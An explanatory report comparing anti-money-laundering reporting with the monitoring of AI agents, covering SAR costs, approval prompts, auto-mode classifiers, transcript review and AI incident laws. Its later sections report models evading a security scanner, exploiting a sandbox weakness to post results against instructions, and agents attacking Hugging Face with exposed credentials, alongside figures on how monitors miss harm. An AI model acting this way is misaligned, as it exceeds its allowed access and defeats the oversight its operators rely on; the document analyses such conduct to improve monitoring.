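The harshest estimate is from Ronald Pol, a critic of the current rules, whose *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) concluded that the policy has "less than 0.1 percent impact on criminal finances". *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and another $8 billion on penalties.

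Pol's $3 trillion covers everything criminals earn, including money that never passes through a bank. It is about 3.6% of world GDP in the late 2010s, the same share that UNODC estimated for criminal proceeds. His $3 billion is also close to the amount in the UN study. If he drew on the same sources, as these matches suggest, his result is not independent confirmation of UNODC's. The drop from 0.2% to 0.1% would then reflect a larger estimate of criminal proceeds, not worse policing. Pol acknowledges that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings cannot be definitive.

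The table shows how each share changes if the guess about criminal money is wrong by a factor of three.

| Estimate | Money stopped | Criminal money | Share | If criminals really handle a third as much | If they really handle three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundered money seized worldwide (2011 study) | $3.1 billion | $1.6 trillion | 0.19% | 0.58% | 0.06% |
| EU criminal proceeds seized, as published | €2.4 billion | €110 billion | 2.2% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
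| EU criminal proceeds seized, with the dropped answers | €8.1 billion | €110 billion | 7.4% | 22% | 2.5% |
| EU criminal proceeds confiscated | €1.2 billion | €110 billion | 1.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Criminal funds recovered worldwide (2020 paper) | $3 billion | $3 trillion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Almost every cell in the table supports the general claim that authorities take only a small part of criminal money. The precise figures are unreliable, and comparing them would not show whether the system is getting better or worse.

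Writers also tend to quote out-of-date totals for laundered money. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) gives the UN estimate of $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* gives the same range for 2025 and traces it to a 1998 International Monetary Fund estimate of 2% to 5% of world GDP. Those amounts are 2% and 5% of a $40 trillion economy, but ECAEF's *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing* puts world GDP in 2023 at $105 trillion, which would make the range $2.1 trillion to $5.3 trillion.

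### What these shares leave out

None of these researchers measured what bank reports contribute. Police can seize a dealer's car without a bank report, and the car still counts in the European total. A prosecutor may also use a SAR to convict a trafficker who has already spent his money, but that conviction adds nothing to any of the totals.

UNODC defended the system by arguing that the main purpose of anti-money-laundering law is to let authorities follow the money to the underlying crime and dismantle the group behind it. If so, the amount of money seized is a poor measure of the law's success. The evidence for this defense is that investigators use the reports extensively, although few cases begin with one.

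The shares also leave out the extra costs that controls impose on launderers who are never caught. Suppose launderers charge a drug dealer 15%, but would charge 10% if banks asked no questions. The dealer then keeps $85 of every $100 instead of $90. If criminals launder $1.6 trillion a year, as UNODC estimates, each percentage point added to the price takes $16 billion a year from the launderers' customers, about five times what authorities seized. Society does not recover this money, because it goes to other criminals, but drug dealing becomes less profitable, so even a small effect on prices could matter more than all the seizures.

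One TD Bank employee took bribes to help launder drug money, which suggests that controls impose some cost on launderers. But this is an anecdote, and researchers have not found a measurable effect. Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, wrote that the effects of controls on the price of laundering and on offenders' willingness to commit crimes were known only anecdotally. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the evidence and found none that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. They did find that the system helps police pursue criminal enterprises.

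According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), the review attributes the failure partly to wealthy countries that did not fully apply their own rules. The United States, for example, left out lawyers and real estate professionals. The review also attributes it to banks, which often profit from launderers' business. Regulators have fined nearly every large American and Western European bank, yet studies find that the fines either have no effect on share prices or raise them slightly. Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* quotes Reuter calling the results of the worldwide effort "somewhere between disappointing and wretched".

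*The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, a commentary from the British think tank RUSI, draws a stronger conclusion from the same review. It reflects a view that the system has plainly failed, and it quotes Nazzari and Reuter as calling the system's failure to reduce crime or laundering "uncontested". The data can't support a claim that strong. UNODC's range for worldwide criminal proceeds is $1.4 trillion to $3.2 trillion, which is so wide that crime could fall by a tenth without the change being visible in the figures.

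UNODC found that the social costs of drug use, such as illness and lost work, are about twice what traffickers earn. If other crimes did similar harm per dollar earned, a system that costs $300 billion a year would roughly break even by deterring crimes that would bring in $150 billion, or 5% of Pol's $3 trillion. The true break-even share is probably higher, because theft partly moves money from one person to another. A benefit of this size could exist and go unnoticed, but it could equally be close to zero.

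*To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) uses a mathematical model of a criminal's decision to launder, in which the likelihood of deterrence depends on how useful dirty money is without being laundered. A street dealer who spends his cash on rent and food loses little if laundering becomes harder. UNODC estimated that 92% of wholesale cocaine profits were available for laundering, but only 46% of retail profits. This suggests that controls would bear mostly on the people at the top of the trade, as investigators want.

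The price of laundering would be easier to study than its volume. Undercover agents and cooperating witnesses sometimes learn what commission a launderer charged, and researchers could collect these figures from many years of court records. If the price had not risen while banks multiplied their spending on compliance, the case that the system deters laundering would be weak. After more than three decades, the system's defenders should be the ones to produce such evidence. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, also found it hard to measure how well the American system works, but after trying several methods they concluded that it "seems far from effective".

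### What banks spend

The best data on American banks' costs come from a small sample. In its 2020 study, GAO estimated that 11 banks and credit unions had direct costs ranging from about $14,000 to $21 million for complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. The three smallest each spent around 2% of their operating expenses, and the three largest each spent less than 1%. Verifying customers' identities accounted for 29% of the cost on average, and reporting suspicious and other activity for 28%. GAO warned that the sample does not represent the industry, and banks of similar size had quite different costs.

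Critics usually quote a much larger figure, $59 billion a year. Anthony uses it for what American institutions spend on the Bank Secrecy Act and cites a 2023 study by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools. But that study also covered Canada, and it included financial crime compliance beyond the Act. For an earlier worldwide edition, LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2021) surveyed 1,015 managers, including some who oversee the enforcement of sanctions. Both the vendor and managers who want a bigger budget or lighter rules benefit when compliance looks expensive.

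GAO's percentages make $59 billion hard to believe as a cost of the Act alone. If that were 1% of the firms' operating expenses, those expenses would total $5.9 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of US GDP. Even at 2%, the small banks' rate, they would total almost $3 trillion.

An estimate built up from the number of reports is also smaller. The Bank Policy Institute estimates that each SAR takes the largest banks 21 hours, and FinCEN assumes roughly $38 an hour. At those rates, the 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025 would cost $3.9 billion. The 21.5 million CTRs would add $1.7 billion at $81 each, the highest cost that anyone gave GAO. If reporting makes up 28% of all compliance costs, the average in GAO's sample, the total would be about $20 billion. The hours and the cost per CTR are high estimates, but the hourly rate dates from 2019 and may be too low. Sanctions work, Canadian firms and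 exaggeration could each explain part of the remaining $39 billion.

Reporting is a modest share of compliance costs, which also limits what regulators could save by reducing defensive filing. FinCEN calculated that doubling the dollar thresholds would have removed 65% of CTRs and 21% of SARs in 2018. Even if banks' reporting costs had fallen by 65%, their total compliance costs would have fallen by only 18%, and a 21% fall in reporting costs would have reduced the total by 6%. Most of the money goes to checking customers, training staff and running the program, which banks would have to do even if they filed only on people they truly suspected. Defensive habits probably add to those costs too, but nobody can tell by how much from the number of reports.

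Estimates of global compliance costs have the same weaknesses. ECAEF cites $213.9 billion for 2020 and $274.1 billion for 2022, and RUSI cites more than $200 billion for 2023. Using ECAEF's 2020 figure instead of Pol's $300 billion, compliance costs about 70 times as much as authorities recover, rather than 100 times. If the true cost were a third of $300 billion, it would still be about 33 times the recoveries. After any reasonable correction, the system still costs more than authorities seize, so it has to be justified by the crimes it helps solve and prevent.

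Pol's critics and supporters could agree that the same money might do more elsewhere. RUSI's commentary raises the question of whether to move resources from low-value reports to real-time sharing between companies and police, as in Britain's Data Fusion partnership and the anti-scam centers in Singapore and Australia. It describes the early results as exciting, but comparing the two approaches would require the kind of evidence that the reporting system lacks.

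### Customers who lose their accounts

Neither GAO's figures nor the vendor's include what customers lose when a bank closes their accounts. Anthony lists this loss as a missing cost of the Bank Secrecy Act.

A bank may save money by dropping the landscaper. Filing four SARs on him in the first year would cost about $300 by FinCEN's estimate of the time involved and about $3,300 by the Bank Policy Institute's, although follow-up reports probably take less time than the first. A small business account may earn the bank less than that. Closing it also removes the risk that an examiner will ask why the bank kept a customer it had reported four times. GAO found that the banks it studied limited higher-risk activities to manage their costs.

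Because SARs are secret, the landscaper can't challenge them, and he must find another bank while his customers' checks and his suppliers' bills keep arriving. A professional launderer probably has accounts elsewhere, so he is better prepared. If the landscaper gives up and deals only in cash, investigators also find it harder to follow his money, which the reports were meant to help them do.

About 85% of SARs, or roughly 4 million a year, are first reports. If one in 100 of these led a bank to close an honest customer's account, about 40,000 people a year would lose their accounts. At an assumed $1,000 each, the damage would be $40 million, far less than the billions that banks spend. But relatively few people would bear all of it, and some could lose their businesses. Banks know how many accounts they close after filing a SAR, and FinCEN could collect the totals without identifying anyone.

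Whole countries are harmed too. According to Global Anticorruption Blog, financial institutions commonly cut ties with certain low-income countries to reduce their risk. South Sudan could not meet the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, and it has had trouble getting international finance and has had its development aid reduced. ECAEF observes that the people shut out are the ones the rules are supposed to protect. Institutions withdraw more because they judge a whole country risky than because of reports on individuals, so filing fewer SARs would do little to bring them back.

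## What monitors of AI agents flag, and who reviews it

Companies that run AI agents now watch them much as banks watch accounts. Software checks what the agents do and raises alerts, which people or other programs review. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Its monitors analyzed more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month, or about 45 an hour for each agent if the two figures cover the same agents. The alerts go to the company's own staff or to the person who set the agent to work, while a bank's SARs go to the government.

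### How harmless steps add up

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicates from a database of 50,000 customers. Deleting 500 records may be exactly what the company wanted, but deleting 40,000 would be a disaster. Each deletion looks as harmless as the first, so a monitor that judges one action at a time has no reason to stop any of them. Cumulative agent monitoring tracks the running total or the sequence of an agent's actions so that someone can judge them together.

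Sometimes the order of the steps matters more than the amount. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company first tried out internally. On one task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful answers privately, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model changed its approach to avoid the scanner and told the user it was doing so. Someone who saw only the second attempt might have taken it for routine work, but seeing the first attempt and the block would have given them good reason to stop it.

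In another test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earlier models gave up when their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, blocked access to GitHub. This one persisted for an hour until it found a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and restored limited access after adding safeguards.

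Harm can also be spread over several agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarizes findings on the attack by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the agents' shared message board. The next day, the same agent worked out how to make a Hugging Face server return files that it should have withheld. Nineteen agents signed 429 messages on the board on July 13 alone.

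A monitor that tallies each agent's actions separately cannot connect an agent that posts a password with another that uses it. The monitor's designer has to choose whose actions to add together. Banks face the same question with cash, which they must total both for the person who brings it in and for the person who owns it.

### Five kinds of monitor

The monitors now in use differ mainly in how much of an agent's work they take in at once.

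| Monitor | What it takes in | What sets it off | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running limit | A count of steps, spending, or records read or deleted | The total passes a set number | Whoever runs the agent, if the software doesn't simply stop it |
| Approval prompt | One proposed action | Any action the user has not approved in advance | The user |
| Action classifier | The user's messages and the agent's commands so far | A risky action that the user did not authorize | The agent at first, then the user after repeated blocks |
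| Whole-run monitor | Everything the agent has done so far | Signs that the agent is evading an instruction or safety rule | The user, while the run is paused |
| After-the-fact review | The transcript, or record, of actions already taken | Activity that another model rates as suspicious | The company's reviewers, after more automatic filtering |

A running limit is the simplest of these and the closest to the cash rule. Waxell, which sells controls for agents, offers caps on an agent's steps and on its tool calls (uses of other programs, such as running a command or fetching a web page). Waxell's Kelly says the totals for data that an agent has affected come from the agent's own software, so a system that reports nothing adds nothing to the total. A bank is in a better position because it counts the cash itself.

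OpenAI built its whole-run monitor after the incidents with its long-running model. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. But it did not publish how many alerts the monitor raises or how many are false. It called the first version "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned it to interrupt users less, which suggests that false alarms were common enough to be a nuisance.

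### People who click approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%.

Most commands are safe, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, so they are willing to object when a question seems worth their time. But plans are partly a matter of taste, and a user may reject one without seeing any danger in it.

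Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
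| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers would have added very little.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more. This is the clearest measurement of alert fatigue among people who supervise agents, but fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts quickly may have been clicking through without reading from the start.

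The experiment probably understates how well people usually review. Testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not hurt their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Still, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is so low that real reviewers could do several times better and still catch less than the classifier. Security analysts, who review alerts as their main job, might catch more than programmers who want to get back to their code, but the experiment did not test them.

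Many users had stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with every permission prompt turned off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to approve almost anything. Approving is the easiest choice for programmers because reading every prompt takes up their own time, whereas filing is the easiest choice for bank employees because excess reports take up investigators' time.

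### What auto mode blocks and what it misses

Auto mode allows some actions without checking them: those that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project the user is working on. The rest go to a classifier, the second model, which blocks or allows each action before it happens. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision.

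More than twenty rules describe what to block, including mass deletion, sending data outside the company and turning off logging. The classifier must also determine what the user authorized. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate versions of a program's code) does not authorize the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

The check starts with a fast pass that errs toward blocking, and the classifier then reasons more carefully about whatever that pass stops. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to send out private data.

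| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. It missed 17% of them, or about nine of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

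In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, the user might have approved a similar action earlier. An analyst at the landscaper's bank has a similar problem, because the analyst can easily see three $9,000 deposits but has difficulty telling why the landscaper made them. The classifier can at least check the user's instructions, though they may not cover the action in question.

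Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, which makes the improvement more convincing. Apollo now sells its own two-stage monitor, and its *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that the monitor catches 92.9% of severe failures. The two companies used different test cases, so we can't tell from these rates which monitor is better.

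A test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, shows how hard it can be to tell what a monitor contributes. The lab planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models resisted nearly all of them on their own. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access to the computer and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review switched on. The monitor made far more difference there because the model resisted fewer attacks by itself.

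Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

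About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business customer, include a block. Anthropic also cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but false alarms alone could produce that rate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one block even if every action is harmless. Gusto would have to review a sample of the blocks to learn how many were justified.

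### A hundred thousand flags and fifty human reviews

After-the-fact monitoring produces the most flags. Another model reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers judge the cases that reach them. Because the actions have already happened, this monitoring can only limit the damage or prevent a repeat.

Anthropic's system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases to human reviewers, according to Mint. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that it checks 50 million to 100 million a week and that people review about one in every one to two million.

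If Anthropic's staff spent ten minutes on every flagged transcript, the company would need about 417 full-time reviewers. The 50 cases that reach people would take a little over eight hours a week. The additional automatic review filters out the rest, so Anthropic's monitoring depends on whether it filters out the right cases. If the company chose 50 because its staff can handle that many, the number doesn't show how many of the other 99,950 needed human review.

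OpenAI's published figures are similar in scale. By March 2026 the company had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' transcripts over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough that OpenAI's safety and security teams could easily have read them all. No conversation set off the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an AI scheming against its developers.

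Low alert numbers are reassuring only if the monitors catch most of the harm. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research center GovAI, argues that this proves little if employees notice only obvious cases. Anthropic tests its monitors on invented transcripts of attacks and reports how many they flag. GovAI objects that Anthropic does not report how many of the flagged transcripts would get through later filtering to a person.

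The objection matters because losses at each stage compound. Suppose a company publishes only one figure, that its first monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts. If the automatic review forwards 60% of those to human reviewers, who recognize 80% of the ones they see, the company identifies about 43% of all harmful transcripts.

GovAI recommends that companies publish what share of the test attacks reaches human reviewers, how many of those the reviewers act on, and how long detection takes. Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from other organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own employees'.

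Anthropic also blocks some actions before they happen. Its online monitor checks every action on its main internal platform and stopped about one decision in 47,000 in August, or roughly 21,000 in total. In testing, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, nearly 200 times that rate. Without knowing which actions the online monitor's total includes, we can't tell whether the monitor is much more lenient than the auto mode Anthropic tested or whether the total includes many routine steps that auto mode would never check.

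### One more incident in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how rare the most serious cases can be. In July 2026 the company disclosed three severe incidents in which models had acted on real systems during misconfigured tests. It had found them by reviewing about 141,000 transcripts, according to Alex Goryachev, who writes about AI agent security. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for a second stage, and found one more.

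That fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The company searched with its own models and tools for studying their inner workings. At ten minutes each, reading the flagged transcripts would have taken people about 1.5 million hours, or almost 770 people a year.

According to Goryachev, Anthropic sized its first review on the assumption that such behavior was rare. The misbehavior was common inside the faulty test environments but extremely rare across all the transcripts, since a search 3,400 times as large found only one additional severe case. Both facts favor searching first where harm is likely, as the first review presumably did. The larger search was still useful, because without it nobody would have known about the fourth incident.

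### A million runs a day

How many reviewers a company needs depends mostly on how many false alarms its monitor raises. Suppose its agents complete a million runs a day, where a run is one task from start to finish, and 100 of those runs are harmful (a base rate of 0.01%). The monitor catches 90 of the harmful runs and also flags some of the 999,900 harmless ones. A reviewer works eight hours a day and spends ten minutes on each alert.

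| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Alerts a day | Precision | Reviewers needed | Harmful runs each reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 210 | One every two or three days |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8.3% | 23 | About four a day |
| 0.01% | 190 | 47% | 4 | About 22 a day |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the number of reviewers needed by 187, and the monitor still catches the same 90 harmful runs. It also makes it easier for the remaining reviewers to do their work well. In the top row, a reviewer reads about 110 alerts for each harmful run and can go whole days without seeing one, so they have little reason to expect that the next alert will matter. If reviewers became as inattentive as the testers who had seen 50 prompts, and recognized only 5% of harmful runs, a staff of 210 would stop four or five harmful runs a day.

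The usual remedy is a second automatic check. Suppose another model reviews the 10,089 alerts and passes on 90% of those about harmful runs and 5% of those about harmless ones. Reviewers would receive 581 alerts, 81 of them correct, and 12 people could handle them, but the company would miss 19 harmful runs a day instead of 10. Anthropic made this tradeoff with auto mode. It is worthwhile only if reviewers recognize a much larger share of the 81 harmful runs than they would have of the original 90.

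Ten minutes may be too short to review the runs that matter most, since an agent can work for hours and leave a long record. If each alert took an hour, the company would need about 1,260 reviewers in the top row and 136 in the next.

The assumed base rate may also be too high for the most severe cases. Anthropic's search found severe incidents at a rate closer to one in 100 million transcripts than one in 10,000. At one harmful run in 100 million, this company would have one about every 100 days. In that time, a monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate would raise about 100,000 false alerts. Lesser harm is much more common, so a monitor may need separate queues for severe and lesser harm.

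### Longer tasks and fixed limits

A harmless agent that works long enough will cross any fixed limit on the total amount of something it uses. If a monitor raises an alert after an agent has read 1,000 records, and the agent's task requires reading 50 an hour, the alert will come after 20 hours. When agents are given longer tasks, a larger share of honest runs reach the limit, and the monitor's precision falls even though no agent behaves worse.

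Auto mode has such a limit. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is available. The table shows how often a harmless run would reach 20 blocks through false alarms alone, assuming each checked action independently has a 0.4% chance of causing a false alarm.

| Checked actions in the run | Expected false blocks | Harmless runs that reach 20 |
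|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | Almost none |
| 2,500 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 40 | More than 99.9% |

A session of ordinary length will never come near the limit. At the 45 decisions an hour that Anthropic's internal agents average, 5,000 checked actions would take at least four and a half days, and longer if many actions skip the check. But while almost no harmless run reaches the limit within 2,500 actions, almost every one does within 10,000. Harmless runs are much less likely to break the rule about three blocks in a row. Under the same assumptions, only about one in 3,000 would do so within 5,000 actions, though the true share is higher because an agent that is wrongly blocked once may try something similar and be blocked again.

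When a run crosses the limit, Claude Code interrupts it and hands it back to a user who approves 97% of prompts and who, if the experiment is any guide, will miss most of the dangerous ones. The limit is meant to bring in human judgment on the longest runs, but that is when people are most likely to be tired of giving it.

The tasks AI agents can complete are quickly getting longer. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. By this measure, GPT-2 could handle tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of around three hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for "at least" 16 hours. An agent may work faster or slower than a person, but longer tasks presumably take more actions.

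Users are also letting agents run longer before they step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks more capable models were not the only cause. Over a similar period, the number of times its own employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A time limit set just above the longest honest runs at the start of those three months would have routinely stopped honest runs by the end.

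As tasks get longer, more runs thus cross a fixed limit, just as inflation pushed more cash deposits over the $10,000 reporting threshold, but much faster. While inflation reduced the real value of a $10,000 deposit, deleting 10,000 customer records does the same damage in a long run as in a short one. A company may reasonably keep a fixed limit on serious and irreversible actions, and accept more false alarms as tasks grow, because the limit still caps the harm one run can do before someone reviews it.

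A limit on the number of actions works best when it counts only those that honest agents rarely need. Only about 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible, according to Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering. At that rate, a limit of 20 irreversible actions would stop an average run after about 2,500 calls, compared with 20 calls if the limit counted every kind. A long enough run would still reach the limit, and some irreversible actions, such as sending an email, are part of ordinary work.

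Companies could instead set the limit for each task. An agent told to remove about 500 duplicates could have a limit of 600 deletions, whether the work took an hour or a week, and a monitor would stop it long before it deleted 40,000 records. Someone would have to estimate the right total in advance, though, and a user who finds this tedious may set the limit far too high. A limit on deletions per hour would need no estimate and would allow for long tasks, but at 600 an hour an agent could delete the 40,000 records in less than three days without exceeding the limit.

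## Which lessons from bank reporting carry over to AI agents

A bank that files a needless suspicious activity report spends a little staff time, and most of the remaining burden falls on the customer and on investigators. A company that raises a needless alert about its own agent bears nearly all the burden itself, because its staff read the alert and its work may stop while they do. The history of defensive filing is therefore a poor guide to internal alerts, but a better one to the reports that AI companies send to outsiders, which include police referrals about their users and incident reports about their models.

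| | SAR | Alert about an agent | Police referral about a chatbot user | Incident report about a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports on whom | A bank on its customer | A company on software it runs | A company on its user | A developer on its own product |
| Who pays for a missed case | Crime victims, and the bank if regulators fine it | The company, and anyone the agent harms | Victims, and the company if they sue | The public, and the developer if the state fines it |
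| Who pays for a false alarm | The customer and investigators | The company | The user and the police | The developer and the state office |
| Who reads it | Investigators, if a search turns it up | Usually another model, then a few staff | The police | A government office |
| Whether anyone learns the truth | Seldom | Often, if someone checks the log | Sometimes, after an investigation | Usually, because the harm has already happened |
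| Whether it comes in time | Seldom, since the bank has 30 days to file | Often, if the monitor can hold the action | Sometimes | No, but it may prevent a repeat |

### Why agents are easier to check than bank customers

A reviewer with doubts about an agent's actions can read the commands it ran and the instructions it received, then ask the user whether they wanted, for example, 40,000 deletions. Bank staff hesitate to ask customers such questions because the customer may be the criminal. An agent's user is more often the person its mistake would harm.

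A company can also test its monitor on cases where it knows the answer. A bank can rerun its software on last year's transactions, but it usually never found out which customers were laundering money, so it can't score the result. If a company hides 100 harmful test runs among its agents' real ones and its monitor flags 90, the monitor probably catches between 83% and 94% of harm of that kind. If the flagged test runs go on to human reviewers, the company can also measure how many the reviewers recognize as harmful.

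Software can read every alert, however many there are, just as the FBI's software already analyzes every bank report it receives. But a SAR arrives without its supporting documents, whereas an agent's transcript contains the commands themselves.

### Where a developer is worse placed than a bank

Severe incidents with AI agents are so rare that a company can hardly learn from experience what precedes them. Anthropic found only four in two searches of past transcripts, whereas investigators confirm thousands of financial crimes every year, even if banks seldom get the results. Planted test runs can supply more examples, but only of the kinds of harm that someone has thought to plant.

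Using one model to monitor another creates a different problem, because the two may fail on the same cases. Suppose two monitors read every run, and each misses 10 of every 100 harmful ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about one of those 100 will get past both. If both run on the same model with similar instructions, they may miss the same ten, and the company will have paid for a second monitor that catches nothing more. A monitor built on another company's model should make fewer of the same mistakes, though models trained on similar text may still have some in common.

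A weakness in a model appears in every agent that runs on it. A bank learns nothing about its other customers from the landscaper's habits, but a flaw that leads one agent to evade a security scanner may lead thousands to do the same. Each confirmed case is therefore more urgent than a single SAR, and more useful, because a company can correct the flaw in all those agents at once.

The largest difference is what the reporter has to lose. A bank that files a SAR is secretly reporting someone else to the government. A developer that reports an incident draws attention to its own failure, and may have to answer to regulators and customers or face lawsuits. Fear of criticism, which leads banks to file, may therefore lead developers to keep quiet. Large penalties for failing to report could reverse that, so the effect depends heavily on the penalties legislators have set.

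### New duties to report AI incidents

California, New York and the European Union all now have laws on reporting AI incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

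- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk by its scale, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, and by causes such as weapons assistance or an unsupervised cyberattack.
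- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act largely copies California's definitions, after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York may also require reports in more cases. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that developers would have to report if they "reasonably believe" an incident has occurred,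 whereas California requires reports only of actual incidents. That article describes the version Hochul signed in December 2025, before the amendments.

The EU's AI Act is broader. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include a single death, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers must report an incident even if the model's link to the harm is indirect.

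| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Highest fine for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
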